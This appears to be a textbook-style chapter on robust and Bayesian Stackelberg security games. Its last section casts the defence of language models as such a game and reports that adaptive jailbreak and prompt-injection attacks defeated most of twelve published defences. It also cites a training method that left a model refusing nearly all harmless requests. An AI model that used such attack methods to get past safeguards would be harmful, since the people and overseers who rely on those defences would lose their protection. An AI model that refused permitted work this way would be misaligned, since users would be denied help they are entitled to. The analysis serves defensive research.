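The proof mixes two defences. The first is the Stackelberg plan, which induces some attack y. The second makes y better for the attacker than every other attack by Δ. The defender plays the second defence with probability δ/Δ and the Stackelberg plan otherwise. Under this mixture, y is better than every other attack by at least δ, so even an attacker who makes mistakes smaller than δ chooses it. The defender's loss rises by at most δ/Δ, because losses never exceed 1.

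This bound can be loose. For the guard, whose losses run from 0 to 10, it allows a loss of 3.92 at δ = 1, which is above the worst-case loss. The actual loss is 2.625.

The bound also implies that the robust loss approaches the Stackelberg loss as δ shrinks to zero, provided Δ is positive. This can fail when Δ = 0. For example, there may be only one defence and two attacks that the attacker likes equally, one giving the defender 1 and the other 0. Favourable tie-breaking then gives the defender 1, but the robust payoff is 0 for every positive δ.

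The loss can also jump when δ passes Δ. Gan and colleagues give a game with five defences, each of which makes a different attack attractive. When the gap Δ is 0.1, the defender's robust payoff is 1 for δ up to 0.1. It drops to 0.8 just above 0.1, and by another 0.2 as δ passes each of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4.

A defender who expects the attacker to make mistakes cannot always choose whichever of the Stackelberg and worst-case plans seems better. In the next game, each cell gives the defender's payoff, then the attacker's.

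| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence 1 | 1, 1/2 | 1/4, 1/2 | 0, 0 |
| Defence 2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 0 |
| Defence 3 | 1/4, 1/2 | 1/4, 1/2 | 1/4, 1/2 |

The Stackelberg plan is Defence 1, which yields 1 if the attacker breaks the tie in the defender's favour and 1/4 otherwise. The worst-case plan is Defence 3, which always yields 1/4. The robust plan is Defence 2, which yields 1/2 as long as δ is at most 1/2, because Attack 3 is then too bad for the attacker to choose even by mistake. The other two plans guarantee 1/4 less, the Stackelberg plan because it relies too much on the attacker's choice and the worst-case plan because it guards against Attack 3.

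### Why the robust plan is hard to compute

The defender can find the worst-case plan by solving one linear program and the Stackelberg plan by solving one for each attack. To find a robust plan, the defender must also decide which attacks to leave within δ of the attacker's best payoff. With n attacks there are 2ⁿ possible groups, and Gan and colleagues' exact algorithm goes through all of them. They prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always come within 1/(2n) of the defender's best payoff, on a scale from 0 to 1.

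The proof turns a known hard puzzle into a game. The puzzle gives 3k objects and a list of triples, and asks whether some k of the triples contain every object exactly once. In the game, each defence is a triple, and there are two kinds of attack besides a harmless default:

- One attack for each object gives the defender nothing. It stays out of BR_δ(x) only if the defender plays the triples that contain the object with a total probability of nearly 1/k.
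- One attack for each triple enters BR_δ(x) as soon as the defender plays that triple with more than a tiny probability, and then gives the defender a payoff equal to that probability.

The defender must therefore play each triple either almost never or quite often. If the puzzle has a solution, the defender gets 1/k by playing the k triples in the solution equally often; otherwise, the defender gets at most about half as much. An algorithm that could tell these two payoffs apart could therefore determine whether the puzzle has a solution.

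The problem is hard when δ is large and the inducibility gap Δ is small. If δ is well below Δ, the mixture from the proof of the bound is a quick approximation. Otherwise, Gan and colleagues give an approximation scheme whose running time grows faster than any polynomial but more slowly than an exponential.

### Rules between a model and a limit

A robust plan protects equally against all mistakes that lower the attacker's payoff by up to δ, but not against larger ones. MATCH, a method for security games, replaces this cut-off with a proportional limit, so that a mistake can raise the defender's loss by at most β times the payoff the attacker gives up.

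In the guard's game, an attacker who goes to A instead of B lowers its own payoff by 16x − 6 and raises the defender's loss by 10 − 16x. With β = 1, MATCH chooses x = 1/2, where both amounts are 2. The defender then loses 3 if the attacker correctly chooses B and 5 if it mistakenly chooses A. With β = 0, MATCH gives the worst-case plan, and as β grows, its plan approaches the Stackelberg plan.

Against a quantal-response attacker with λ = 1, the plan x = 1/2 has an expected loss of 3.24, which matches the loss of the best plan against this attacker to two decimals. So a defender without data on past attacks can sometimes do about as well as one who knows λ exactly.

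*Monotonic maximin*, which Jiang and co-authors proposed in 2013, assumes only that the attacker never chooses a worse attack more often than a better one. Quantal response satisfies this assumption for every λ. The defender plans for the most harmful attacker who satisfies the assumption.

This gives the guard the worst-case plan. When x is between 3/8 and 5/8, the attacker prefers B, but an attack on A does more damage. The most harmful attacker that the assumption allows therefore attacks each site half the time, for a loss of 5 − 2x. The loss falls as x rises to 5/8, where it is 3.75.

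In the three-target game, however, where the defender gains 1, 2 or 3 by catching the attacker, monotonic maximin recommends equal cover, which is the Stackelberg plan. All three targets are then worth the same to the attacker, so it attacks them equally often and the defender gets 2/3 on average, compared with 6/11 under the worst-case plan. But this guarantee requires an exact tie, so a small error in the defender's estimate of the attacker's payoffs can reduce it to 1/3.

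### Pirates and doors

Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010), in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, tested several plans on people. Their own method, COBRA, guards against every reply within ε of the best, much as Gan and colleagues do with δ. (At exactly ε below the best, COBRA's attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour, although closer to the best it does the opposite. Gan and colleagues consider this inconsistent.)

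COBRA also allows for *anchoring*. Psychologists have found that people who know nothing about the chances of several events treat them as equally likely, and that they are slow to give up this assumption. COBRA therefore assumes that the attacker perceives the defence

$$x'=\alpha\cdot\text{(equal probabilities)}+(1-\alpha)\,x,$$

where α is 1 for an attacker who has seen nothing and 0 for one who sees the probabilities correctly.

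To an attacker with α = 1/2, a guard who spends 1/4 of its time at A seems to spend 3/8 of its time there. The guard can then commit to x = 1/4, and if the attacker breaks the tie in the guard's favour, the guard loses 1.5 instead of 2.25. If the attacker is not biased, it goes to A and the guard loses 7.5.

The experiments had 218 participants, who played 2,960 games. Three pirates guarded eight doors, like dog teams at the eight terminals of Los Angeles International Airport, and the participant tried to steal treasure from an unguarded door. Each door had its own rewards and penalties for both sides. Participants saw 0, 5 or 20 rounds of the pirates' earlier positions, or the exact probability of a guard at each door. Forty people played each combination of payoffs, guarding plan and observation. In the main experiment, participants started with 8 dollars and gained or lost 15 cents per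 point.

Pita and colleagues used four sets of payoffs, one of them zero-sum. They chose the other three so that small deviations from the predicted reply would hurt a Stackelberg defender, most in the first of these and least in the third. The next table shows the results for that first set when participants knew the exact probabilities. COBRA used ε = 2.5 and no anchoring.

| Plan | Payoff the defender expects | Lowest payoff at any door | Participants who chose a door at least as good for the defender as expected |
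|---|---|---|---|
| Stackelberg | 0.39 | −5.00 | 12.5% |
| COBRA without anchoring | −0.36 | −4.58 | 70% |
| Worst case | −1.63 | −1.63 | 100% |

Random choice among eight doors would match the prediction 12.5% of the time, so participants chose the door that the Stackelberg plan predicted no more often than chance. The defender's average payoff under this plan was −2.19, whereas the worst-case plan gives the defender at least −1.63 whichever door the attacker chooses. A version of COBRA with anchoring averaged −0.33.

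In the first two sets of payoffs combined, this version beat every other plan, including the worst-case plan, by a statistically significant margin whenever participants had seen at least five rounds. In the third set, the Stackelberg plan did significantly better than all the others when participants knew the probabilities, and the results with 5 and 20 rounds were inconclusive. So a defender who ignores attackers' mistakes may still do best if those mistakes do little harm.

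In the zero-sum game, the Stackelberg plan, the worst-case plan and COBRA without anchoring are identical, as theory predicts. Adding anchoring to COBRA helped the defender when participants had seen five rounds, but hurt when they had seen more and the defender still assumed the same bias.

Anchoring made the largest difference when participants had no observations. In the second set of payoffs, increasing α from 0 to 1 raised the defender's average payoff from −1.46 to 0.70. People chose doors as if the pirates were equally likely to be at any of them, and COBRA placed the pirates at the doors such people would choose. This plan is nearly deterministic, so a defender could not safely repeat it against attackers who learn.

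Some of COBRA's success may come from the researchers' choices. They used three sets of payoffs in which mistakes lead to large losses, and they set α and ε partly by trial. After COBRA did worse than the Stackelberg plan in the third set, they tried α = 0.5 on 40 new participants and reported an average of −1.35, versus −1.50 for the Stackelberg plan. The best value of α was often above zero even when participants knew the exact probabilities, which the theory of anchoring does not explain. Pita and colleagues suggest that people have trouble reasoning about complicated strategies.

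### Models against limits

*Improving Resource Allocation Strategy against Human Adversaries in Security Games* (Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2011) computes plans from quantal response and from prospect theory, which holds that people overweight small probabilities and mind losses more than they enjoy equal gains. In the paper's experiments with people, a plan based on quantal response outperformed COBRA.

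MATCH then reversed the ranking. In tests on 253 people who played 5,956 games with perfect, limited or no observation, it significantly outperformed plans based on quantal response, even when the modellers had a lot of data from which to estimate λ. This cast doubt on whether modelling human behaviour was worth the effort.

Researchers modelled attackers who respond imperfectly with subjective utility quantal response. In experiments with 547 people and 11,102 games, a plan based on this model significantly outperformed MATCH. In a larger game, it outperformed MATCH once the model had enough data. Security intelligence experts chose more rationally than the online workers who took part. Against the experts, the model-based plan still outperformed one that assumed perfect rationality, but its advantage over MATCH was smaller.

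More data alone thus did not change the ranking of the two approaches; the model also had to become more realistic. With one badly fitting parameter, quantal response remained worse than a plan that limited the damage from mistakes, even with extra data. Even the successful model learned from people playing the same kind of game for small sums, and a defender will rarely have thousands of observations of real attackers.

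None of these results shows that a fitted model beats the pure worst-case plan in every game. MATCH, like COBRA, uses the attacker's payoffs and gives up some protection against unlikely attacks. With Pita and colleagues' first set of payoffs, the worst-case plan did better than the Stackelberg plan but worse than COBRA with anchoring, which used both the attacker's goals and its mistakes.

### Outside the laboratory

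*Improving Resource Allocation Strategies Against Human Adversaries in Security Games*, the 2013 extension of Yang and colleagues' study, notes that most deployed systems, including ARMOR and IRIS, assumed perfectly rational attackers. An exception is PROTECT, which schedules patrols for the United States Coast Guard and, according to An and Tambe (2012), uses algorithms based on quantal response. Its use shows that the Coast Guard found the schedules workable, but attacks on ports are too rare to learn how attackers respond to them, to estimate λ or to compare one plan with another.

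Wildlife patrols provide more data. Poachers return to the same parks, so rangers can compare where they patrolled with where they later found snares. Researchers have fitted both forms of quantal response to this kind of repeated game. But rangers find only some of the snares, and they find a larger share where they patrol more. A model fitted to the snares they find may therefore underestimate poaching in areas they rarely patrol.

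## Defending against several types of attacker

A defender may have to prepare for attackers who differ from one another. Airport police, for example, plan for terrorists who want to do as much damage as possible and for thieves who avoid targets that are expensive to attack. Game theorists call each possible set of attacker payoffs a *type*. In a *Bayesian Stackelberg game*, the attacker knows its own type, but the defender knows only how likely each type is. These probabilities are the defender's *prior*.

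Let p_t be the probability of type t, and let S_t(x) be the defender's loss when type t makes its best response to x. The Bayesian defender minimizes its average loss,

$$\min_x\ \sum_t p_t\,S_t(x).$$

*Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (2026) uses this definition with strong tie-breaking, which guarantees that a best defence exists.

A defender without a prior can plan for the worst type instead, by minimizing the largest S_t(x). Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala, in *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To*, point out that the imaginary adversary who picks the type in this calculation wants to hurt the defender, while the attacker it picks still pursues its own payoff.

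An even more cautious defender ignores goals altogether and plans for the union of all the types' attacks. If W(x) is the largest loss that any attack in the union can cause, then for every defence and every prior

$$\sum_t p_t\,S_t(x)\ \le\ \max_t S_t(x)\ \le\ W(x).$$

If one type wants to maximize damage and can make every attack in the union, its S_t(x) equals W(x), so planning for the worst type is the same as planning for the union. Ehrenberg and colleagues' result about payoff matrices follows from the same argument.

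### A saboteur and a thief

Suppose two types might attack the guard's sites. The saboteur wants to do as much damage as possible. The thief gains what the defender loses, but an attack on A costs it 4. The saboteur attacks A if x is below 5/8, and the thief attacks A only if x is below 3/8. Between these two values, the saboteur goes to A and the thief to B. If the saboteur has probability p, the average loss there is

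$$10p(1-x)+6(1-p)x\ =\ 10p+(6-16p)\,x.$$

If p is below 3/8, this rises with x, so the guard does best at x = 3/8. If p is above 3/8, it falls with x, so the guard does best at x = 5/8. Values of x below 3/8 or above 5/8 are never better.

| Defence | Loss to the saboteur | Loss to the thief | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 3/8 | 6.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 + 4p |
| x = 5/8 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.75 |

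The worst-case plan for the union of attacks is also x = 5/8. A Bayesian defender therefore reaches the same answer as a worst-case planner if it assigns the saboteur a probability above 3/8. The defender only needs to know whether the probability is above or below 3/8.

Mistakes about the prior do more harm in one direction than in the other. A defender that believes p is 0.2 chooses x = 3/8, and if p is really 0.5, it loses 4.25 on average instead of 3.75. If it chooses x = 5/8, its loss does not depend on p.

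With only two types, the plan jumps from 3/8 to 5/8. With a continuous range of types, it can settle in between. For example, suppose the attacker's cost at A is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. An attacker goes to A if its cost is below 10 − 16x, so the average loss is

$$6x+\frac{(10-16x)^2}{10},$$

which is smallest at x ≈ 0.51. About 19% of attackers then go to A, and the defender loses 3.40 on average. The worst-case plan would deter even the attacker with no cost, but it raises the average loss to 3.75.

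### The least favourable prior

The largest of several losses is also their largest weighted average, because the average is greatest when all the weight is on the largest loss. Planning for the worst type is therefore the same as planning for the worst prior:

$$\min_x\max_t S_t(x)\ =\ \min_x\max_p\ \sum_t p_t\,S_t(x).$$

Here the worst prior can change with x. A Bayesian has to fix the prior first, and then the largest loss that any prior can lead to is

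$$\max_p\min_x\ \sum_t p_t\,S_t(x).$$

A prior that reaches this maximum is called *least favourable*. The Bayesian loss under this prior is never larger than the worst-type loss, because a max-min value never exceeds the corresponding min-max value.

The two are equal if every S_t is continuous and convex in x and the set of defences is convex and compact. The average loss is then convex in x and linear in p, so Sion's theorem applies. Zero-sum attackers satisfy the convexity condition when the defender can randomize, because each S_t(x) is then the maximum of several linear functions of the defender's probabilities. In that case, the worst-case plan for the union is a Bayesian plan for the least favourable prior.

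For example, suppose one attacker can reach only A and another only B, and each always attacks. The losses are 10(1 − x) and 6x. The Bayesian guard always stays at B if the prior probability of the first attacker is below 3/8, and always at A if it is above 3/8. At exactly 3/8, every x gives an average loss of 3.75. This least favourable prior takes the place of the attacker's mixed strategy in the zero-sum game, where a single attacker hits A with probability 3/8 in equilibrium.

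Knowing the least favourable prior is not enough to find the worst-case plan. Under that prior, every x gives the guard the same average loss, but only x = 5/8 limits the loss to 3.75 against both attackers.

### When no prior supports the worst-case plan

Attackers with their own goals can make S_t(x) jump, so that it is no longer convex. Suppose one attacker cares only about site A and another only about site B, and either can stay at home. Each gains 3 from a successful attack, loses 1 if the guard catches it, and breaks ties in the defender's favour. The first expects 3(1 − x) − x = 3 − 4x from attacking A, so it stays at home if x is at least 3/4. The second expects 3x − (1 − x) = 4x − 1 from attacking B, so it stays at home if x is at most 1/4.

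| Defence | Loss to the attacker who wants A | Loss to the attacker who wants B |
|---|---|---|
| x = 1/4 | 7.5 | 0 |
| x = 5/8 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| x = 3/4 | 0 | 4.5 |

The plan x = 5/8 still minimizes the loss against the worst type, at 3.75, and it is also the worst-case plan for the union. A Bayesian guard would never choose it, because it deters neither attacker and one of two other plans always has a lower average loss. Let p be the probability of the attacker who wants A. Then x = 1/4 completely deters the other attacker and loses 7.5p on average, while x = 3/4 completely deters the attacker who wants A and loses 4.5(1 − p). The smaller of these losses is at most about 2.81, which it reaches at p = 3/8.

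The guard can close the gap by randomizing over commitments. Each month it could commit to x = 3/4 with probability 5/8 and to x = 1/4 with probability 3/8, and let attackers see which it has chosen. Its expected loss is then 2.81 against either attacker. Letchford and colleagues note that a defender has no reason to randomize over commitments when it faces a single known type. The same is true when it has a prior over several types, because the average expected loss over several commitments cannot be lower than that of the best one. Randomizing can help a defender who plans for the worst type, but not if an attacker can wait for a month that suits it. The attacker who wants A would wait until the guard committed to x = 1/4.

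### Minimax regret

Planning for the worst type can leave a lot of loss on the table against the others. A defender without a prior can instead compare its loss with what it could have achieved if it had known the type. Its *regret* against type t is

$$S_t(x)-\min_{x'}S_t(x'),$$

and the *minimax regret* plan makes the largest regret as small as possible.

The guard's lowest possible loss is 3.75 against the saboteur and 2.25 against the thief. For x between 3/8 and 5/8, its regrets against them are 6.25 − 10x and 6x − 2.25, respectively, which are equal at x = 17/32.

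| Plan | Loss to the saboteur | Loss to the thief | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 3/8 | 6.25 | 2.25 | 2.50 |
| x = 17/32 | 4.69 | 3.19 | 0.94 |
| x = 5/8 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 1.50 |

The regret of 0.94 is also the most that a Bayesian guard can gain on average from learning the attacker's type. At p = 3/8, a guard who doesn't know the type loses 3.75, while one who does loses 3/8 × 3.75 + 5/8 × 2.25 = 2.81.

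Under minimax regret, including an attacker who is easy to manage can weaken the defence against a dangerous one. Suppose the defender adds a third type, whose cost at A is 8. The defender could limit its loss against this type to 0.75 by choosing x = 1/8, so its regret at larger values of x is 6x − 0.75. The minimax regret plan moves to x = 7/16, and the loss to the saboteur rises from 4.69 to 5.63. The worst-case plan stays at x = 5/8.

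### Where the prior comes from

A defender who faces many attackers can estimate the prior from their choices of site. If the guard commits to x = 1/2, the saboteur attacks A and the thief attacks B, so the guard can tell the type from the site. If 20 of the first 100 attacks are on A, the guard can be fairly confident that p is below 3/8 and move to x = 3/8. Until it moves, it loses about 3.4 per attack instead of 3.05.

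Letchford and colleagues study a defender who faces one type of attacker and knows none of its payoffs. The defender commits to a defence, sees the attack, and looks for the boundaries where the attacker's best response changes. For the guard there is one boundary. Each observation halves the interval that contains it, so ten observations locate it to within about a thousandth. In larger games, the defender first tries random commitments until it has seen every attack that is a best response to a reasonably large share of defences, and then searches for the boundaries between them. The method assumes that a new attacker arrives each round or that the attacker thinks only about the current round. Otherwise the attacker could mislead the defender, as in Gan, Guo and colleagues' model of fake payoffs.

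Learning is harder with several attackers at once. *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2025) points out that the number of type combinations grows exponentially with the number of attackers. Ten attackers with two possible types each have 1,024 combinations.

### Why several types are harder to plan for

Against one known type, the defender solves one linear program for each attack. Against several types, it has to consider every combination of replies. For the saboteur and the thief there are four:

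- Both attack A. This requires x ≤ 3/8, and the loss is at least 6.25.
- The saboteur attacks A and the thief B. This requires x between 3/8 and 5/8.
- Both attack B. This requires x ≥ 5/8, and the loss is at least 3.75.
- The saboteur attacks B and the thief A. No x makes both of these best responses.

With m attacks and n types, there are mⁿ combinations. Conitzer and Sandholm proved in 2006 that the Bayesian problem is NP-hard.

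The older approach, the *Harsanyi transformation*, merges all the types into one attacker, whose single action is a list with a reply for each type. The defender then solves one linear program per list. Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues (2008), in *Playing Games for Security*, avoid the merger with an algorithm called DOBSS, which was the core of ARMOR. It uses a variable q_t(y) that is 1 if type t chooses attack y and 0 otherwise, and a variable a_t for the highest payoff that type t can get. In the notation used here, the defender solves

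$$\min\ \sum_t p_t\sum_{d,y}x(d)\,q_t(y)\,L_t(d,y)$$

subject to the usual conditions on probabilities, exactly one chosen attack for each type, and

$$0\ \le\ a_t-\sum_d x(d)V_t(d,y)\ \le\ M\,\bigl(1-q_t(y)\bigr)\quad\text{for all } t,y,$$

where M is a very large number. The left-hand inequality means that no attack is worth more than a_t to type t. If q_t(y) = 1, the right-hand side is zero, so attack y must be worth exactly a_t and is therefore a best response. If q_t(y) = 0, the right-hand inequality has no effect. The objective multiplies x(d) by q_t(y), but replacing the product with a new variable z_t(d, y) makes the whole problem linear except for the whole-number variables.

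Paruchuri and colleagues prove that finding each attacker type's best reply separately gives the same result as finding the merged attacker's best list of replies. If a list is best for the merged attacker, each reply on it must be best for its type, because otherwise changing that reply would raise the merged attacker's payoff. Conversely, if every reply is best for its type, no other list can give the merged attacker a higher payoff.

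With ten attacks and five types, the merged attacker has 100,000 actions, while DOBSS has 50 whole-number variables. DOBSS may still have to consider all 100,000 combinations in the worst case, but it can usually discard most of them early. In a two-site game like the guard's, for example, each type switches sites at one value of x, so 14 types divide the range of x into at most 15 intervals, and at most 15 of the 16,384 combinations can occur.

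Paruchuri and colleagues tested DOBSS on random games in which a robot's patrol covers two houses and robbers differ in how they value the goods and how much they mind getting caught. In games with two houses and 14 types, the older method took about 1,000 seconds and DOBSS took less than 0.1 seconds. With four houses, the older method could handle only five types within the 30-minute limit, while DOBSS solved games with 14 types in under 400 seconds. With seven houses, DOBSS ran out of time in almost all games with more than eight types. The defender's payoffs from the best commitment and the best Nash equilibrium were equal in games with two and three houses, but with four houses the Nash payoff was almost 8% lower on average.

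The best commitment is also hard to approximate. If payoffs are never negative, the defender can find the best commitment against each type alone, weight its payoff against that type by the type's probability, and choose the commitment with the highest weighted payoff. With n types, this gives at least 1/n of the best possible payoff, because the best possible payoff is a sum of n terms, none larger than that highest weighted payoff. Letchford and colleagues show that no polynomial-time method can guarantee a substantially better fraction for all games unless P = NP.

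*Generalized Principal-Agency* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2022) shows that the problem becomes tractable if the defender can ask the attacker for its type and tailor its commitment and its recommended attack to the answer. The rules must make it worthwhile for each type to answer honestly. This approach suits an employer offering a menu of contracts better than it suits a guard. If the guard promised x = 5/8 to saboteurs and x = 3/8 to thieves, every saboteur would claim to be a thief, because it could gain 6.25 instead of 3.75.

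### Payoffs known only within a range

A defender may know a range for each of the attacker's payoffs, but neither a short list of types nor a prior. Let V⁻(x, y) and V⁺(x, y) be the lowest and highest values that attack y could have for the attacker. If the ranges are independent of each other, the attacks that some possible attacker would choose are, ties aside, those for which

$$V^+(x,y)\ \ge\ \max_{y'\ne y}V^-(x,y').$$

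The defender then minimizes its largest loss over these attacks. This set of attacks changes with x, as the set of near-best replies did in the robust Stackelberg equilibrium.

Suppose the attacker's cost at A is between 3 and 5. An attack on A is possible if x is below 7/16, so the best plan is x = 7/16, with a loss of 2.63. If the cost could be anything from 0 to 8, the best plan is x = 5/8. When the range is wide enough, as when mistakes are large enough, the best plan is the worst-case plan over the whole attack set.

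Kroer, Farina and Sandholm (2017), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games and Extension to Limited Lookahead*, solve this problem for games in which the players move several times. When each outcome has its own independent range, their program is about the same size as the one for known payoffs. In their model, as in the guard's, the attacker replies after the payoffs are settled, so different payoffs can lead to different replies. They contrast this with standard robust optimization, which would look for one reply that is best for the attacker under every possible payoff, though such a reply often doesn't exist.

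A problem can be much harder when the attacker chooses from a continuous range of goals instead of a finite list. Buchheim, Henke and Hommelsheim (2021), in *On the Complexity of Robust Bilevel Optimization With Uncertain Follower's Objective*, consider a leader who moves first, an adversary who then picks the follower's goal, and a follower who optimizes for that goal. In their proof, the follower picks n numbers between 0 and 1, and the adversary decides for each number whether the follower wants it high or low. The adversary can therefore force any of the 2ⁿ combinations of zeros and ones, and the leader needs a plan that works against all of them. This problem is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, one level above NP-complete. With a finite list of possible goals, the leader can check them one by one, and the problem is no harder than an NP-complete one. In ordinary robust optimization, by contrast, ranges usually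 leave a problem as easy as it was, while finite lists often make it hard.

The algorithm in Lefebvre and Thürauf's *Robust Bilevel Optimization with a Wait-and-See Follower* solves the problem for a few scenarios, with a separate follower for each. It then finds the scenario that does the most harm to the resulting plan, adds it to the list, and solves the problem again. The paper applies this to uncertainty about the follower's constraints, but the guard can use the same loop for costs. If the guard starts with a cost of 4, it chooses x = 3/8. The most harmful cost between 3 and 5 is then 3, which sends the attacker to A. With both costs on the list, the guard chooses x = 7/16. No cost in the range then causes a larger loss than the guard has planned for, so the loop stops.

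Lefebvre and Thürauf also show that the most harmful scenario need not be at an extreme of the range. For example, a poor attacker might choose a small local target and a rich attacker might choose a distant one, while only attackers of moderate means would choose the target where the defender loses most. A defender who checked only the poorest and richest attackers would miss this scenario.

### Between the average and the worst case

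A defender who has a prior but doesn't fully trust it can give extra weight to the types that cause large losses. Sinha (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures*, studies a family of such criteria. In that paper, the uncertainty concerns conditions in the environment that neither player knows when it acts, and there is one type of attacker. The same formulas can be applied to a prior over types. With losses in place of payoffs, the *entropic* criterion is

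$$\frac1\theta\log\sum_t p_t\,e^{\theta S_t(x)}\ =\ \max_q\Bigl[\sum_t q_tS_t(x)-\frac1\theta\sum_t q_t\log\frac{q_t}{p_t}\Bigr].$$

The right-hand side describes an adversary who can replace the prior p with another prior q, but incurs a penalty that grows as q moves away from p. When θ is close to zero, the penalty is so large that q stays at p, and the defender minimizes its average loss. As θ grows, the penalty disappears and the defender plans for the worst type.

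If the saboteur has a probability of 0.2, the guard's plan changes with θ as follows.

| θ | Best x | Loss to the saboteur | Loss to the thief | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 or less | 0.375 | 6.25 | 2.25 | 3.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.516 | 4.84 | 3.09 | 3.44 |
| 1 | 0.570 | 4.30 | 3.42 | 3.60 |
| No limit | 0.625 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.75 |

For every plan strictly between 3/8 and 5/8, the adversary's q assigns the saboteur probability 3/8. At this prior, a Bayesian guard would be indifferent between all these plans.

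*Mean-semideviation*, another criterion in the family, is the average loss plus γ times the average amount by which losses exceed that average. For the guard, this raises the saboteur's weight from p to p + γp(1 − p). With γ = 1, the guard switches from 3/8 to 5/8 when p passes about 0.21 instead of 0.375, but it never chooses a plan in between.

The attacker in Sinha's model can also be risk-averse. It may then strictly prefer to spread its attacks, because this protects it against bad conditions at any one target, whereas an attacker in an ordinary Stackelberg game never gains by randomizing. In experiments with wildlife protection data from Lobéké National Park, more risk-averse attackers spread their attacks over more targets, and the defender moved its patrols accordingly. Even approximating the best defence in this model is NP-hard with only one type of attacker.

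Sinha also cites work by Ananthanarayanan and Kroer on a defender who plans for every prior in a set. The guard still chooses x = 3/8 if it believes the probability of a saboteur is between 0.1 and 0.3, but chooses x = 5/8 if that probability might be as high as 0.5.

### Classifiers and several kinds of perturbation

An attacker might alter a picture by changing every pixel slightly, by changing a few pixels a lot or by rotating it. Let B₁(u), …, B_k(u) be the sets of altered pictures that k types of attacker can make from u. An engineer can train on the average over the types or on the maximum:

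$$\mathbb E\Bigl[\frac1k\sum_i\max_{u'\in B_i(u)}\ell(\theta,u',c)\Bigr]\quad\text{or}\quad\mathbb E\Bigl[\max_i\max_{u'\in B_i(u)}\ell(\theta,u',c)\Bigr].$$

Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh compared these two objectives in 2019. Training on the average loss is Bayesian planning with the same probability for every type, and training on the maximum loss is worst-case planning for the union. Both require searching every set for every picture, so training against three types takes about three times as many attack steps as training against one. In 2020, Pratyush Maini, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter proposed a single search that repeatedly tries one step of each kind and keeps the step that raises the loss most.

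The union is a harsher test than the worst single type because it lets the attacker choose the type separately for each picture. Suppose two types of attack each fool a classifier on 30% of pictures, but never on the same ones. The average error and the error against the worst type are both 30%, while the error against the union is 60%. The union is the right test for an attacker who can use every type, but it overstates the danger if each attacker has only one.

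Protecting against one type can also mean giving up protection against another. Suppose that half of all messages are spam and a filter can recognize spam perfectly from either the sender or the text alone. One type of attacker can fake the sender, another can rewrite the text, and both want the filter to make errors of any kind. In every attacked message, the sender and the text then indicate different labels, so the only design choice that matters is how the filter classifies such messages.

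| Filter's answer when sender and text disagree | Error, fake sender (%) | Error, rewritten text (%) | Average error (%) | Error against the union (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the sender | 100 | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Trust the text | 0 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Always answer "spam" | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

All three filters classify every unaltered message correctly. Training on the average favours none of them, because equal probabilities are the least favourable prior here, while training on the maximum selects the last one. If the engineer knows that 80% of forgers rewrite the text, trusting the sender lowers the average error to 20%. But if all the forgers switched to faking senders, that filter would be wrong on every attacked message, while the filter trained on the maximum would still be wrong on only half.

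## Language models and attackers that adapt

An engineer protecting an image classifier can specify which altered images an attacker may produce, even if there are several kinds. Nobody can do this for a large language model, because the attacker can send anything the model accepts. Developers therefore prepare for a list of known attacks or train a second model to look for new ones.

### What plays each part

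The defender is the developer, and the defence is the trained model and any filters on its inputs and outputs. The attack set contains every input an attacker could send, including whole conversations and text planted in web pages or files the model reads. The defender's loss is 1 if the output is harmful or serves the attacker, and 0 otherwise. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish two problems. In a *jailbreak*, the user tries to get output that the developer wants the model to withhold. In a *prompt injection*, an outsider tries to turn the model against its own user, for example to obtain private data.

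The model reads the input before it replies, so the attacker may seem to move first. But the developer fixes the model's *policy*, its rule for replying, before release, and attackers can then try inputs on the released model. The developer therefore commits first, as in a Stackelberg model. Let π(y) be the reply to input y, and ℓ(y, r) the loss from reply r. If the developer could choose the reply to every input separately, then

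$$\min_{\pi}\max_{y}\ \ell(y,\pi(y))\ =\ \max_{y}\min_{r}\ \ell(y,r),$$

because a policy that gives the least harmful reply to each input has the smallest possible loss everywhere, and so also the smallest worst case. This policy would be a worst-case plan for any attack set, even one that the developer does not know.

Real models fall short of it for two reasons. A model uses the same parameters for all inputs, so training it on one input also changes its replies to others. The right reply may also depend on who is asking, since a pharmacist and a poisoner can ask the same question. The developer then has to trade errors against each other, as with the ambiguous messages in the spam filter, and the outcome depends on the inputs used in training.

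The loss must also count refusals of harmless requests, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would minimize the worst-case loss. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports a case close to this. A training method called LLM-LAT almost eliminated harmful answers from a small Llama model, but the share of harmless test requests that the model answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%.

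### Testing against a list

A list of known attacks is a fixed attack set that omits many possible attacks, so the largest loss on the list can understate the worst case. Better optimization against the list cannot fix this. A filter that blocks exactly the listed inputs is already optimal, with zero loss on the list, but it leaves the model as vulnerable as before to every other attack. The guard's planning software had the same flaw when it simulated only attacks on B.

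Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, using fixed lists of attacks or general-purpose attack programs that were not tailored to the defence. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and used a lot of computing power. The table gives the success rates.

| Approach | Defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
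|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% each |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% each |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% each |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

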